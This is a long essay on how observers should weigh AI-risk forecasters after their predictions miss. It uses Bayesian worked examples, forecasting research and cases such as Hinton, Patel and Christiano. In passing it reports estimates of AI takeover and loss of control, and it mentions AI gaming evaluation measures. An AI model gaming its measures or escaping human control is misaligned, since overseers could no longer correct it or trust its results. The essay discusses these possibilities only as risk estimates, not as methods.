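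Nothing has settled whether the early arguments for AI risk justified a 50% chance of doom. One of Garfinkel's reasons for doubting it has become weaker. He had pointed out that many researchers no longer found the case for a sudden takeoff convincing, a takeoff being the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, for example, treat a takeoff during 2027 as a real possibility. A critic of the post had also argued that the danger is much the same whether a takeoff lasts a week or a year. (Whether AI systems' good grasp of human values refutes the early warnings is a separate dispute.)

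The coherence arguments never belonged on a list of failed predictions. No event could show who is right about them, so they can't count for or against anyone's forecasting. The theorem behind them proves that agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions act as if they were maximising the average value of some quantity. Shah had objected that little or nothing about what a real AI system will do follows from this, and Garfinkel agreed. But after Shah and another reader explained that Yudkowsky might have meant something more defensible, Garfinkel said he might remove the example.

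As of 2026, Yudkowsky's record includes two clear failures from around age 20, one large mistake from nearly ten years later, two unresolved disputes, and a couple of later successes. This is a good reason to distrust his most extreme probabilities. It's much less clear that he is a worse guide than other people who have thought about AI risk for as long, because nobody in the dispute graded those people's predictions the same way.

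### Ruling thinkers in

Three years earlier, Scott Alexander had defended reading unreliable people in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half the hypotheses are false and half are as important as relativity. He says the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and would still be extremely valuable if only one hypothesis in a thousand were good, because scientists could test them all and discard the bad ones. Isaac Newton spent years looking for codes in the Bible, but physicists still used his theory of gravity. Alexander concludes that one excellent idea should make someone worth reading, and that a single terrible idea shouldn't rule them out.

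This works only as well as the reader's ability to reject bad ideas. Take a thinker who produces 100 ideas, ten of them good:

| Reader | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Can't tell the difference and accepts half of everything | 5 | 45 | 10% |

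The first reader gains a lot from this thinker, while the third would be better off with a textbook. Alexander similarly advises people who doubt they can spot mistakes to read someone who reliably presents the conventional view. He also accepts that after 99 stupid ideas, a reader should suspect that the hundredth has a flaw they haven't noticed.

A commenter on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* had often made the same argument to persuade people to keep listening to a brilliant but unreliable acquaintance, and had come to regret it. The commenter said that some thinkers mislead or manipulate their listeners and that one person may not notice, so a community needs ways to warn its members. Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet a charismatic person face to face.

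Alexander's policy works well for ideas but doesn't help with estimates. A reader can check an argument for a false premise, but a bare "99%" gives the reader nothing to check, so it deserves no more trust than the person's record and knowledge justify.

### Halving one weight and keeping the other

Ruth, a hypothetical observer, wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident by 2035 because another AI system missed its faults. Before reading anything, she puts the chance at 10%. She then reads an essay by Tomas, who argues that companies increasingly use one AI system to inspect another, that both learned from much the same data, and that they therefore tend to miss the same faults. He puts the chance at 90%.

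Ruth checks the argument and finds test results in which pairs of AI systems do miss the same faults, so she raises her own estimate to 25%. She also thinks Tomas knows things he hasn't put in the essay, so she gives his estimate a weight of 40% and her own 60%. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 25% = 51%.

Then she looks up his record and finds that only ten of the twenty earlier events he gave a 90% chance happened. She halves the weight on his number but keeps the 25%, because the test results haven't changed.

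| What Ruth could do | Weight on Tomas's number | Her own estimate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore his record | 40% | 25% | 51% |
| Halve the weight on his number and keep the argument | 20% | 25% | 38% |
| Halve the weight on his number and discard the argument | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Ignore his number and keep the argument | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Keep the full weight but treat his 90% as 50% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

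If she discarded the argument because of his record, her estimate would be 12 percentage points lower for no good reason. Even if she ignored his number, reading his argument would have raised her estimate to two and a half times what it was. Ngo's method, shown in the last row, corrects his number before using it. Here it gives nearly the same answer as halving the weight, so an observer needn't always choose between Ngo and Garfinkel.

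Ruth should be careful not to count Tomas's argument twice. His 90% estimate rests partly on the argument in his essay, which she has already used to raise her own estimate. She should therefore give his number weight only for what he knows beyond the essay, and less weight the more completely he explains himself. If the essay contained everything he knew, she would have little reason to defer to him, even if his record were excellent.

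Keeping the argument's weight exactly the same is also a slight simplification. Suppose Ruth would say 30% if she were sure the argument was sound and 10% if she knew it had a fatal flaw. Her estimate of 25% then means she sees a one-in-four chance that she has missed such a flaw. By Alexander's principle about the hundredth idea, Tomas's record might raise that chance to 40%, which would lower her estimate from 25% to 22%. The change is small because she checked the evidence herself.

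### When only the record is left

Now suppose Tomas's argument depends on mathematics that Ruth can't follow. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound, so her own estimate is 20%. After learning about his record, she might lower that chance to 30%, and her estimate would drop to 16%. Because she can't check the argument herself, his record affects her estimate much more than it otherwise would, and she has to discount his argument as well as his number.

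Ruth can still find out which steps of Yudkowsky's argument his opponents accept. Soon after Garfinkel's post, Christiano published a list of the points on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, and Ngo thought the agreements reflected well on Yudkowsky's record. Agreement from a well-known opponent is stronger evidence than agreement from a disciple, for the reason Goldman gives. Knowing what both sides accept also helps an outsider see what they dispute. If they agree on the mathematics and disagree only about how companies will behave, Ruth may be able to judge the companies' likely behavior for herself.

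Otherwise, she could use the average opinion of intelligent people who have spent a long time on the question. Garfinkel suggests this as an improvement on following one famous person, but warns that it's far from ideal. Some of those people deserve more weight than others. People who worry about AI are also more likely to study its risks, so the average estimate of the risk may be too high.

The obvious alternative, following whoever has the best record, can go wrong when everybody does it. Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin and updated their beliefs, some with more random error than others, and all could see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. The community was less accurate when the scientists also adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records than when they relied on their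 own tosses. It also became worse at recognising its best members, because everyone settled too early on the views of a few. Real observers of AI have far patchier records to go on than these scientists did. If records are all Ruth has, she should probably spread her trust over several people who reached their views separately, even if one of them has the best record.

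## How experts respond to failure and what an admission adds

Ruth's count of Tomas's ten misses leaves out what he did after each one. He may have explained them away, or admitted them and changed how he makes forecasts. Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for nearly 20 years, and as part of that project he examined how they behaved after their forecasts failed.

### Excuses and half-hearted revisions

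Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position. Tetlock then compared how far the experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have under Bayes' rule.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory about some country. She gives an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and 60% if it's wrong, and the event happens. Her odds on the theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so her confidence should drop from 80% to 57%.

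Hardly anyone moved that far. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and tolerate contradictions between them. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and surprised hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the example, a typical fox would end up 67% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog 76%.

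Experts who didn't want to change their views said that their timing was off, that the predicted outcome had almost happened, or that they had been unlucky, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book. Tetlock also describes experts who said they had made the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous.

Ines could use most of these in November. She could say that her prediction was off by less than two years, that the company nearly ran out of money before it finished the system, or that things with a 15% chance do sometimes happen. All three might be true, and the last certainly is, so an observer should allow for it. But if she would have taken full credit had the accounts stayed undone, she is using luck to explain only her failures, and she can never learn anything from her record.

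Saying that only the timing was wrong is a poor defence of a forecast whose purpose was to give a date. It is a better defence of a claim about where a technology is heading, especially if the expert gives a new date that could also prove wrong, which is roughly what Lakatos's test for repairs requires.

Collins also reports that few of the experts considered how likely an event would be if their own understanding was wrong. Without that probability, they couldn't work out how much a surprise should change their minds. An observer can often get it from the expert's opponents, so it is better to redo the calculation from what everyone said beforehand than to accept the expert's own account of how much confidence they have lost. Written forecasts also help, since many people wrongly remember expecting what happened. Foxes were less prone to this than hedgehogs.

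### Small steps and sudden conversions

Small revisions are a better sign of an expert's skill than a sudden, complete change of mind. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project who worked alone on a total of 481 questions. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved the probability by about 20 percentage points with each change. The researchers split each person's questions into two random halves and used how the person revised forecasts in one half to predict their accuracy in the other.

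Volunteers who changed their forecasts often and by small amounts were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, while those who made large, infrequent changes were about half a standard deviation less accurate. People who often re-entered the same number also did slightly worse. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and typically changed their estimate by 11 points.

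A forecaster wouldn't necessarily improve by shrinking every revision. Forecasters who made small changes tended to start with good forecasts that needed little correction, while those who made frequent changes tended to get more accurate over time. When the researchers simulated making each change 20 to 30% larger, scores improved by only about 0.3%, so these volunteers hardly underreacted. Tetlock's experts probably had a harder task, because they were revising their belief in theories that some had held for years, while the volunteers were revising probabilities for single events and had regular scores to learn from.

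An expert who changes an AI forecast from "decades away" to "two years away" in one announcement may be right to do so. But such a large jump suggests that the old forecast was poor, or that the expert had ignored many smaller pieces of evidence. The change itself is no reason to defer to the expert more.

The way an expert revises forecasts is most useful to an observer who has little other evidence of the expert's accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues accounted for past accuracy, the link between small revisions and future accuracy shrank by about three-quarters. Few AI experts have a long record of scored forecasts, so their revisions may be worth watching. However, the link may not hold for AI forecasts, which often cover decades, because half the questions in the study lasted less than three months.

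### What an admission is evidence of

The November result favours Omar over Ines by 3 to 1 whether or not she admits her miss. An admission mainly helps an observer work out what she believes now. Her dates probably still contain the old error if she has admitted nothing, but they no longer do if she has found the faulty assumption and changed them.

An admission can also be evidence of character, but only if a more stubborn person would have been less likely to make it. Nearly everyone concedes once a result is widely reported. Suppose 95% of open-minded forecasters would admit such a miss, and 80% of stubborn ones. The admission then favours open-mindedness by only 1.2 to 1. If a decent excuse is available, the figures might be 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6 to 1. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why an early admission, made while excuses are still available, is stronger evidence.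 Litt conceded his bet more than three years before its deadline, and Cotra called her 2026 forecast too low when it still had nine months to run.

How much an admission should count also depends on what the expert gives up. "I underestimated AI" is easy to say in a year when almost everyone did. "I assumed that efficiency would improve by 30% a year, the true figure was far higher, and my plan for the 2040s no longer makes sense" gives observers something to check and commits the speaker to a change.

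Victor wrote in January 2025 that AI "could transform accounting sooner than many people think". That wording is too vague to be proved wrong, so he has no failed predictions to admit and may look like a safer guide than Ines.

Victor shouldn't look much safer than Ines. Since he gave no probability, an observer can only use what forecasters with his background would have said. Suppose they would have given the accounts 20% on average. The likelihood ratio is then 20/15, or about 1.3 in Victor's favour, far less than the 3 to 1 in favour of Omar, who had published a better number. If the average had been 10%, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1 in Ines's favour. Unlike Victor's sentence, her published spreadsheet also gives other people something to correct.

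### How audiences treat people who were wrong

Experts have some reason to fear for their reputations. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed a view of an adviser quickly and revised it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

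This unevenness makes sense when the questions are easy. If good advisers are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, a right answer favours "good" by 1.5 to 1, while a wrong answer favours "poor" by 4 to 1. On hard questions, a right answer should count for more than a wrong one. If good advisers are right 40% of the time and poor ones 10%, a right answer favours "good" by 4 to 1, while a wrong answer favours "poor" by 1.5 to 1. Predicting the year in which AI will first do something is usually a hard question, so observers who judge such predictions as they would judge a plumber's advice will penalise misses too much.

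Experiments on scientists suggest that the response to an error can matter more than the error. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result. The participants then rated X again after hearing about various later events. These are the changes in standardised units (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium:

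| What happened next | X's ability | X's ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated it, failed to get the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated it, failed to get the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X never checked the result and moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failure made participants doubt the original result but think better of X. It improved their view of X's ability about as much as being proved right did. Smaller samples of students and psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, though the researchers were more forgiving of someone who moved on.

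Scientists seem to overestimate how much a failed replication will hurt their reputation. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) randomly assigned 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce either their own favourite finding or somebody else's. Those who imagined their own finding expected about one standard deviation more damage to their reputation than the others reported when judging somebody else (partial η² = 0.23). Participants judging somebody else rated a scientist who admitted being wrong about half a standard deviation higher than one who still insisted that the effect was real (partial η² = 0.06).

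Neither experiment compared admitting doubt with not mentioning it. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) made that comparison in the second of its two experiments, which had 702 participants in total. German-speaking participants read an invented interview with a psychologist and rated the credibility of his future work on a six-point scale. They rated it 4.28 when he expressed doubts about an old finding, 3.63 when he said he had none, and 4.24 when he didn't raise the matter. Compared with silence, denying doubt lowered his rating by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while admitting doubt barely raised it.

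That seems to conflict with the bottom row of the table, where moving on did the most harm. The results probably differ because Ebersole and colleagues told their participants that X had chosen not to check, whereas readers of the neutral interview had no reason to think anything was missing. People punish silence when someone points it out, and Victor benefits because nobody points out his.

In their first experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues also found that a promise to adopt "some" reforms in future research raised trust as much as a promise to adopt "many". Readers apparently responded to the promise and paid little attention to its extent, so an expert can win back trust without promising many reforms.

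All three papers on scientists used short, imaginary cases, and none involved a forecaster who had given a probability. They also measured what people think of someone who admits a mistake, not whether that person's next claim is more likely to be true, which no participant could check.

### Would punishing misses make experts vague?

Suppose a correct public forecast adds one unit to an expert's reputation, a failed one subtracts three, and a vague remark changes nothing. The expert can then expect to gain from a public forecast only when more than 75% sure it is right. Experts would mostly withhold forecasts on questions where well-informed people disagree, and observers could learn most from those forecasts.

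Some evidence suggests that worries about reputation distort what experts say. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) describes a laboratory game in which a reporter received private information about an uncertain event and sent a message to an evaluator, who later compared the message with what happened. Reporters wanted to seem well informed, and they often misreported what they knew, even when honest reporting could have been a stable strategy for everyone.

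Established experts may have the most to fear from a failed prediction. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an expert who advises a series of people. If failures reveal at least as much about the expert as successes do, the private evidence the expert needs before recommending action gets stronger, or at least no weaker, as their reputation improves. By this logic, the most trusted experts would take the fewest risks with their predictions.

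This argument gives observers a reason to praise Ines for publishing a number, invite her to speak and hire her, but no reason to believe her 2028 date. The simplest remedy is to stop treating forecasters who make no testable predictions as if they had a good record. If observers gave Victor the weight they would give an average forecaster with his background, he would gain much less by being vague.

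Praising admissions also has a drawback. If an apology restores all the trust that a miss destroyed, a forecaster can be wrong and apologise every year without losing any trust. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, sees it happen, admits the mistake gracefully, and then does the same thing again. If a rival said 30% both times, the odds favour the rival by 6 to 1 after the first miss and by as much as 36 to 1 after the second, regardless of the apologies.

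An admission should count for more if the forecasts improve afterwards. A forecaster who says "I was too slow" implies that their next errors won't all be in the same direction. If the next five milestones also arrive earlier than predicted, the forecaster either misdiagnosed the problem or never acted on the diagnosis, and observers should go back to adjusting the forecaster's dates themselves. Improvement takes time to show, so for about a year after an admission, observers can't tell from results alone whether it was useful.

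### Saying in advance what a miss would change

A forecaster can make a later admission much harder to fake by writing down beforehand what each result would mean. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to do this in autumn 2025 for a prediction by Anthropic. The company had told the US government that March that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

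Greenblatt first made Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 testable. In his reading, powerful AI could run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would have failed. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic's wording varied from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

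With those two numbers, a failure would favour Greenblatt by 94/50, or about 1.9 to 1, and a success would favour Anthropic by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. So Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from a failure alone, but he thought it very important that supporters of the prediction admit the failure and change their views.

Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act if Anthropic was right. The company had published few earlier milestones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed that this hadn't happened, and considered it a poor measure anyway, since AI could write most of a company's code while speeding up its engineers by much less than that suggests. So he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, using a compressed version of the AI 2027 scenario. On that schedule,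 AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and replace them by December. He expected progress to be three or four times slower, and set out how both sides should respond to four possible versions of 2026:

| Progress in 2026 | Greenblatt's own response | What he thought Anthropic should do |
|---|---|---|
| About as he expected, with AI doing nearly day-long tasks by December | Move his dates slightly later | Admit the error, rely more on trends and be more cautious |
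| On the fast schedule until June | Move his dates much earlier | Become somewhat more confident |
| Slower than he expected | Move his dates later | Change its views even more than in the first case |
| Faster than he expected but behind the fast schedule | Move his dates earlier | Probably move its dates later |

The bottom row is the most useful, because the same result would bring the two sides closer together. It also looks like the best description of 2026 so far. On Greenblatt's trend line, AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and METR reported slightly more than that in May. According to his own table, Greenblatt should now expect powerful AI sooner than he did. Anthropic's prediction hasn't been resolved, but a 6% chance looks too low after METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

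A forecaster can consistently plan to move his dates later if things go about as he expects, as Greenblatt did in the table. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of automating AI research by 2029. They see an 85% chance of an ordinary year, which would lower the figure to 15%, and a 15% chance of a very fast year, which would raise it to about 48%. The average is still 20%, but the most likely change is a small decrease. So a forecaster who makes several small revisions in the same direction isn't necessarily being stubborn, and the AI Futures Project's repeated revisions are less suspicious than they first appear.

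The weakness of Greenblatt's exercise is that he wrote the tests himself. Anthropic never agreed to his definition, his 50% or his schedule, so it could reject all three without going back on anything it had said. A forecaster's own statement is harder for her to reject. In January 2025 Ines could have written that if an AI system closed the accounts before 2027, she would shorten her doubling time and stop claiming there was time to set up a testing agency, but would still want outside testing. Observers could then have held her to that statement in November.

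She might still have had a good reason not to follow her rule. If the company had trained its system almost entirely on ledgers, the result would be weaker evidence about AI in general than she had assumed when she wrote the statement. But she would have to explain publicly why the rule no longer applied, and observers could ask whether that explanation was any better than "off on timing".

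## Experts surprised by AI progress who became more alarmed, less alarmed or did not move

Experts who admit that they underestimated AI sometimes also raise their estimate of its danger. An observer then has to decide how far to trust them and, separately, how worried to be. Trusting an expert less can make the observer more worried.

### Less trust, more alarm

Suppose an observer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. An expert the observer respects puts it at 5%, and the observer gives the expert's figure 60% of the weight:

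0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%

AI then does something that the expert had called very unlikely. The expert raises the estimate to 20%, and the observer cuts the expert's weight to 40%:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

The observer now trusts the expert less and is twice as worried. Ignoring the expert completely would have raised the observer's estimate from 7% to 10%, because the expert's lower figure had been holding it down. Even if the expert had stuck to 5%, giving that figure less weight would have raised the observer's estimate to 8%.

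This assumes that the observer takes a simple average, keeps the same estimate of their own throughout, and gives themselves the weight they take from the expert. Here is what happens if only the observer's own estimate is different:

| Observer's own estimate | Before the miss | After the miss | Ignoring the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 14% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 9.2% | 2% |

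Ignoring the expert makes an observer less worried only if the observer was the less worried of the two to begin with.

The most doubtful assumption is that the observer's own estimate does not change, even though the observer saw the same surprising result. If it rises from 10% to 15%, the overall estimate after the failed prediction is 17%. That figure partly double counts the result, because the expert's 20% is also a response to it. Reducing the expert's weight may also be a mistake, because an expert who has found and fixed a bad assumption may deserve more trust at 20% than they did at 5%.

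Trusting an alarmed expert less after a failed prediction can make an observer less worried, even if the prediction failed because AI progressed faster than the expert expected. Suppose the expert puts the risk at 50% and the observer's own estimate is 10%. If the observer cuts the expert's weight from 60% to 40%, the combined estimate falls from 34% to 26%. In November 2026 AI sped up research more than even Daniel Kokotajlo had expected. Anyone who trusted him less for that reason, and changed nothing else, became less worried.

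### Alarm that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, noticed that each new AI system made some people much more worried, even when they had expected it to be about that good. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that this is usually a mistake. People who expect an advance, and expect to be alarmed when they see it, should be partly alarmed already.

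His example is someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still years away, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. So their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Someone who says 10% today and 50% on the day GPT-6 comes out has made a mistake, even if both answers felt natural.

As with Greenblatt's plan, it's fine to predict the direction of a change, because a one-in-five chance of dropping to 10% balances the likely rise from 42% to 50%. But nobody can consistently expect a large rise. Today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance that it will grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*. That is why the confident sceptics in the 2023 study could expect to move so little.

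Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These imply a risk of about 8% if such AI arrives. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened when it arrived than an 8% risk would warrant, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

Worry can still rise steadily without any mistake in reasoning. Carlsmith borrows Katja Grace's example of a boat heading down a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The risk of death starts at 8% and will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. Similarly, for people who expect very powerful AI but think it will probably be safe, each year of fast progress makes very powerful AI more likely.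 But their worry should rise by something like a quarter rather than fivefold.

He adds two cautions. First, people should count a fear they expect to feel later only if it's likely to reflect good judgment. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will panic on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate of a crash today. Second, people whose old estimate was wrong should change it as far as the evidence requires, even if that makes them look inconsistent.

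### Hofstadter and Hinton in 2023

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had doubted AI for decades. In that 1979 book, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave fluent answers without understanding them. A year later, after GPT-4, he told a podcast interviewer that his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines as intelligent as people were too far off to worry about, but now he thought AI might soon surpass humanity and could conceivably destroy it.

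AI progress had frightened Hofstadter long before then. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes in a 2019 book how he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that a bag of simple tricks would be enough to reproduce human creativity, which would make it much shallower than he had believed. He wasn't afraid at the time that AI would attack people. A program that composed passable imitations of Chopin had already shaken him in the 1990s.

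GPT-4 confirmed a fear Hofstadter had described nine years earlier, but that fear was mostly about human worth. Because he had long been hard to impress, his shock is decent evidence of how far AI had come by 2023, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. By Carlsmith's standard, his shock also came late, because in 2022 a successor to GPT-3 was obviously on its way and he could have asked himself what he would think if it didn't seem hollow.

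Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now he thought it was 5 to 20 years away. He was impressed that new systems could, for example, explain why a joke is funny. His more theoretical reason was that thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which brains can't do. This led him to suspect that digital intelligence was better than biological intelligence.

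Hinton had been pessimistic for years about what would happen once such AI arrived. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said that he didn't expect it before 2070, and that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Like Leila in the earlier example, he mainly changed his mind about when it would arrive. His error about timing is therefore little reason to doubt his view on control, though it doesn't support that view either.

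Geoffrey Hinton's predicted dates deserve a substantial discount, and they could be too early or too late. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training them. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Hinton's latest warning, given at the lectures held in his name in Toronto in November 2026, that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

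### What Patel gave up and what he kept

Dwarkesh Patel brought his date for superintelligence forward by several years in about three months. Before that, in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself moderately bearish about the short term. AI companies were then training their systems on web browsing, spreadsheets and other tasks whose results a computer can check. Patel wrote that if AI was about to start learning the way people do, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". He also used revenue as a test, arguing that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do office work as well as people. He put actual revenue four orders of magnitude short of that.

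AI's progress in mathematics surprised Patel. In his November essay, he recalls that about two years earlier he asked Dario Amodei why AI systems that had read so much weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. By autumn 2026, they were doing this in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results.

Patel changed his mind less than his new date suggests. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he no longer assumes that AI has to learn like a person before it can transform anything. He now thinks AI research resembles mathematics because its results are easy to check. Researchers can test whether a change in training method makes a system better at predicting text it hasn't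 seen. He argues that a system good at little except this research could then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that its successors could learn everything else.

Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't game. Patel replied with a study he did with a Princeton student, which compared the data and system designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering it and generating it artificially, which doesn't take expertise in other subjects. That answers part of Wu's objection, but somebody still has to decide what counts as better when the goal is, say, exercising good judgment rather than predicting text well.

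Patel had treated the absence of discoveries as a reason for doubt, so their arrival should have shifted his view. It is harder to say how far, because he had asked about discoveries in general and these came in the subject where results are easiest to check.

Some of the change was also overdue. He cites METR's report on Anthropic, published eight days before his essay, but Anthropic had already announced in September that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, OpenAI's heaviest internal users had increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day. Those figures measure use, not progress, so METR's report did add something. But Carlsmith's arithmetic is why Mowshowitz is right to ask people who changed their minds that month what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

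Patel's practical conclusions have become more urgent. Two weeks after the essay, he wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense, and that antagonising China is a bad idea if a treaty may be necessary. The shorter timeline is enough to support those conclusions, even for someone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than they thought last year.

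### How much of Christiano's alarm is surprise?

Paul Christiano's warnings that month were starker. He said in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. A week earlier, he had told an audience in Toronto that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development went at full speed, according to Wells (2026, *Driverless*).

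Christiano became more alarmed, though recent events seem to have partly fit his earlier expectations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, names two things that changed Christiano's view: the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and METR's finding about Anthropic. But Christiano also said in the interview that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In Toronto he described recent events as roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

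He had linked powerful AI to loss of control by December 2021 at the latest. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he compared handing work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. If they proved bad, their employer would have nobody else to turn to and could not overrule them.

His older numbers allow an estimate of how much of the change is about timing. In 2023 he published a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030. If the 22% applied whenever such AI arrived, the risk of a takeover by 2030 was about 3%. He now puts the risk at about 10% for a single year. Dividing that by his one-third chance of superintelligence gives a 30% risk if superintelligence arrives. His actual estimate of that risk is probably higher, because his 10% allows for companies slowing down and his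 one-third doesn't.

The definitions differ, so these comparisons are rough. Christiano's estimate of the danger once such AI exists seems to have risen by about half, while the probability he gives to its arriving very soon rose several times over. By Carlsmith's limit, Christiano in 2023 could have given at most a one-in-three chance that his estimate of the risk by 2030 would later triple. The tripling was therefore a real surprise, in the same direction as the error in his low forecast for Olympiad gold, but it doesn't discredit his earlier thinking.

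In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress should at first continue on about the same timescale as before. This older view fits the new numbers less well, because superintelligence within a year is compatible with it only if progress is already extremely fast. Anyone who took from him the view that there would be a long, visible run-up should now rely on it less.

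Part of his alarm is about security at AI companies, and doesn't depend on forecasting capabilities. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, far enough to take most of their research methods. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and race ahead. Someone who thinks his one-in-three estimate is much too high can still check whether the companies' security is that bad.

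### Barnett's case for less alarm

AI progress can also surprise people in a reassuring way. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that it had. He thought that other people, not he, had made a failed prediction and should admit it.

For years, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had warned that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down, so an AI would end up pursuing a botched version of them. GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and anyone could ask for its judgment. Barnett concluded that specifying human values had turned out to be much easier than MIRI had expected and that its researchers should become more optimistic, though he didn't claim that this solved the whole problem.

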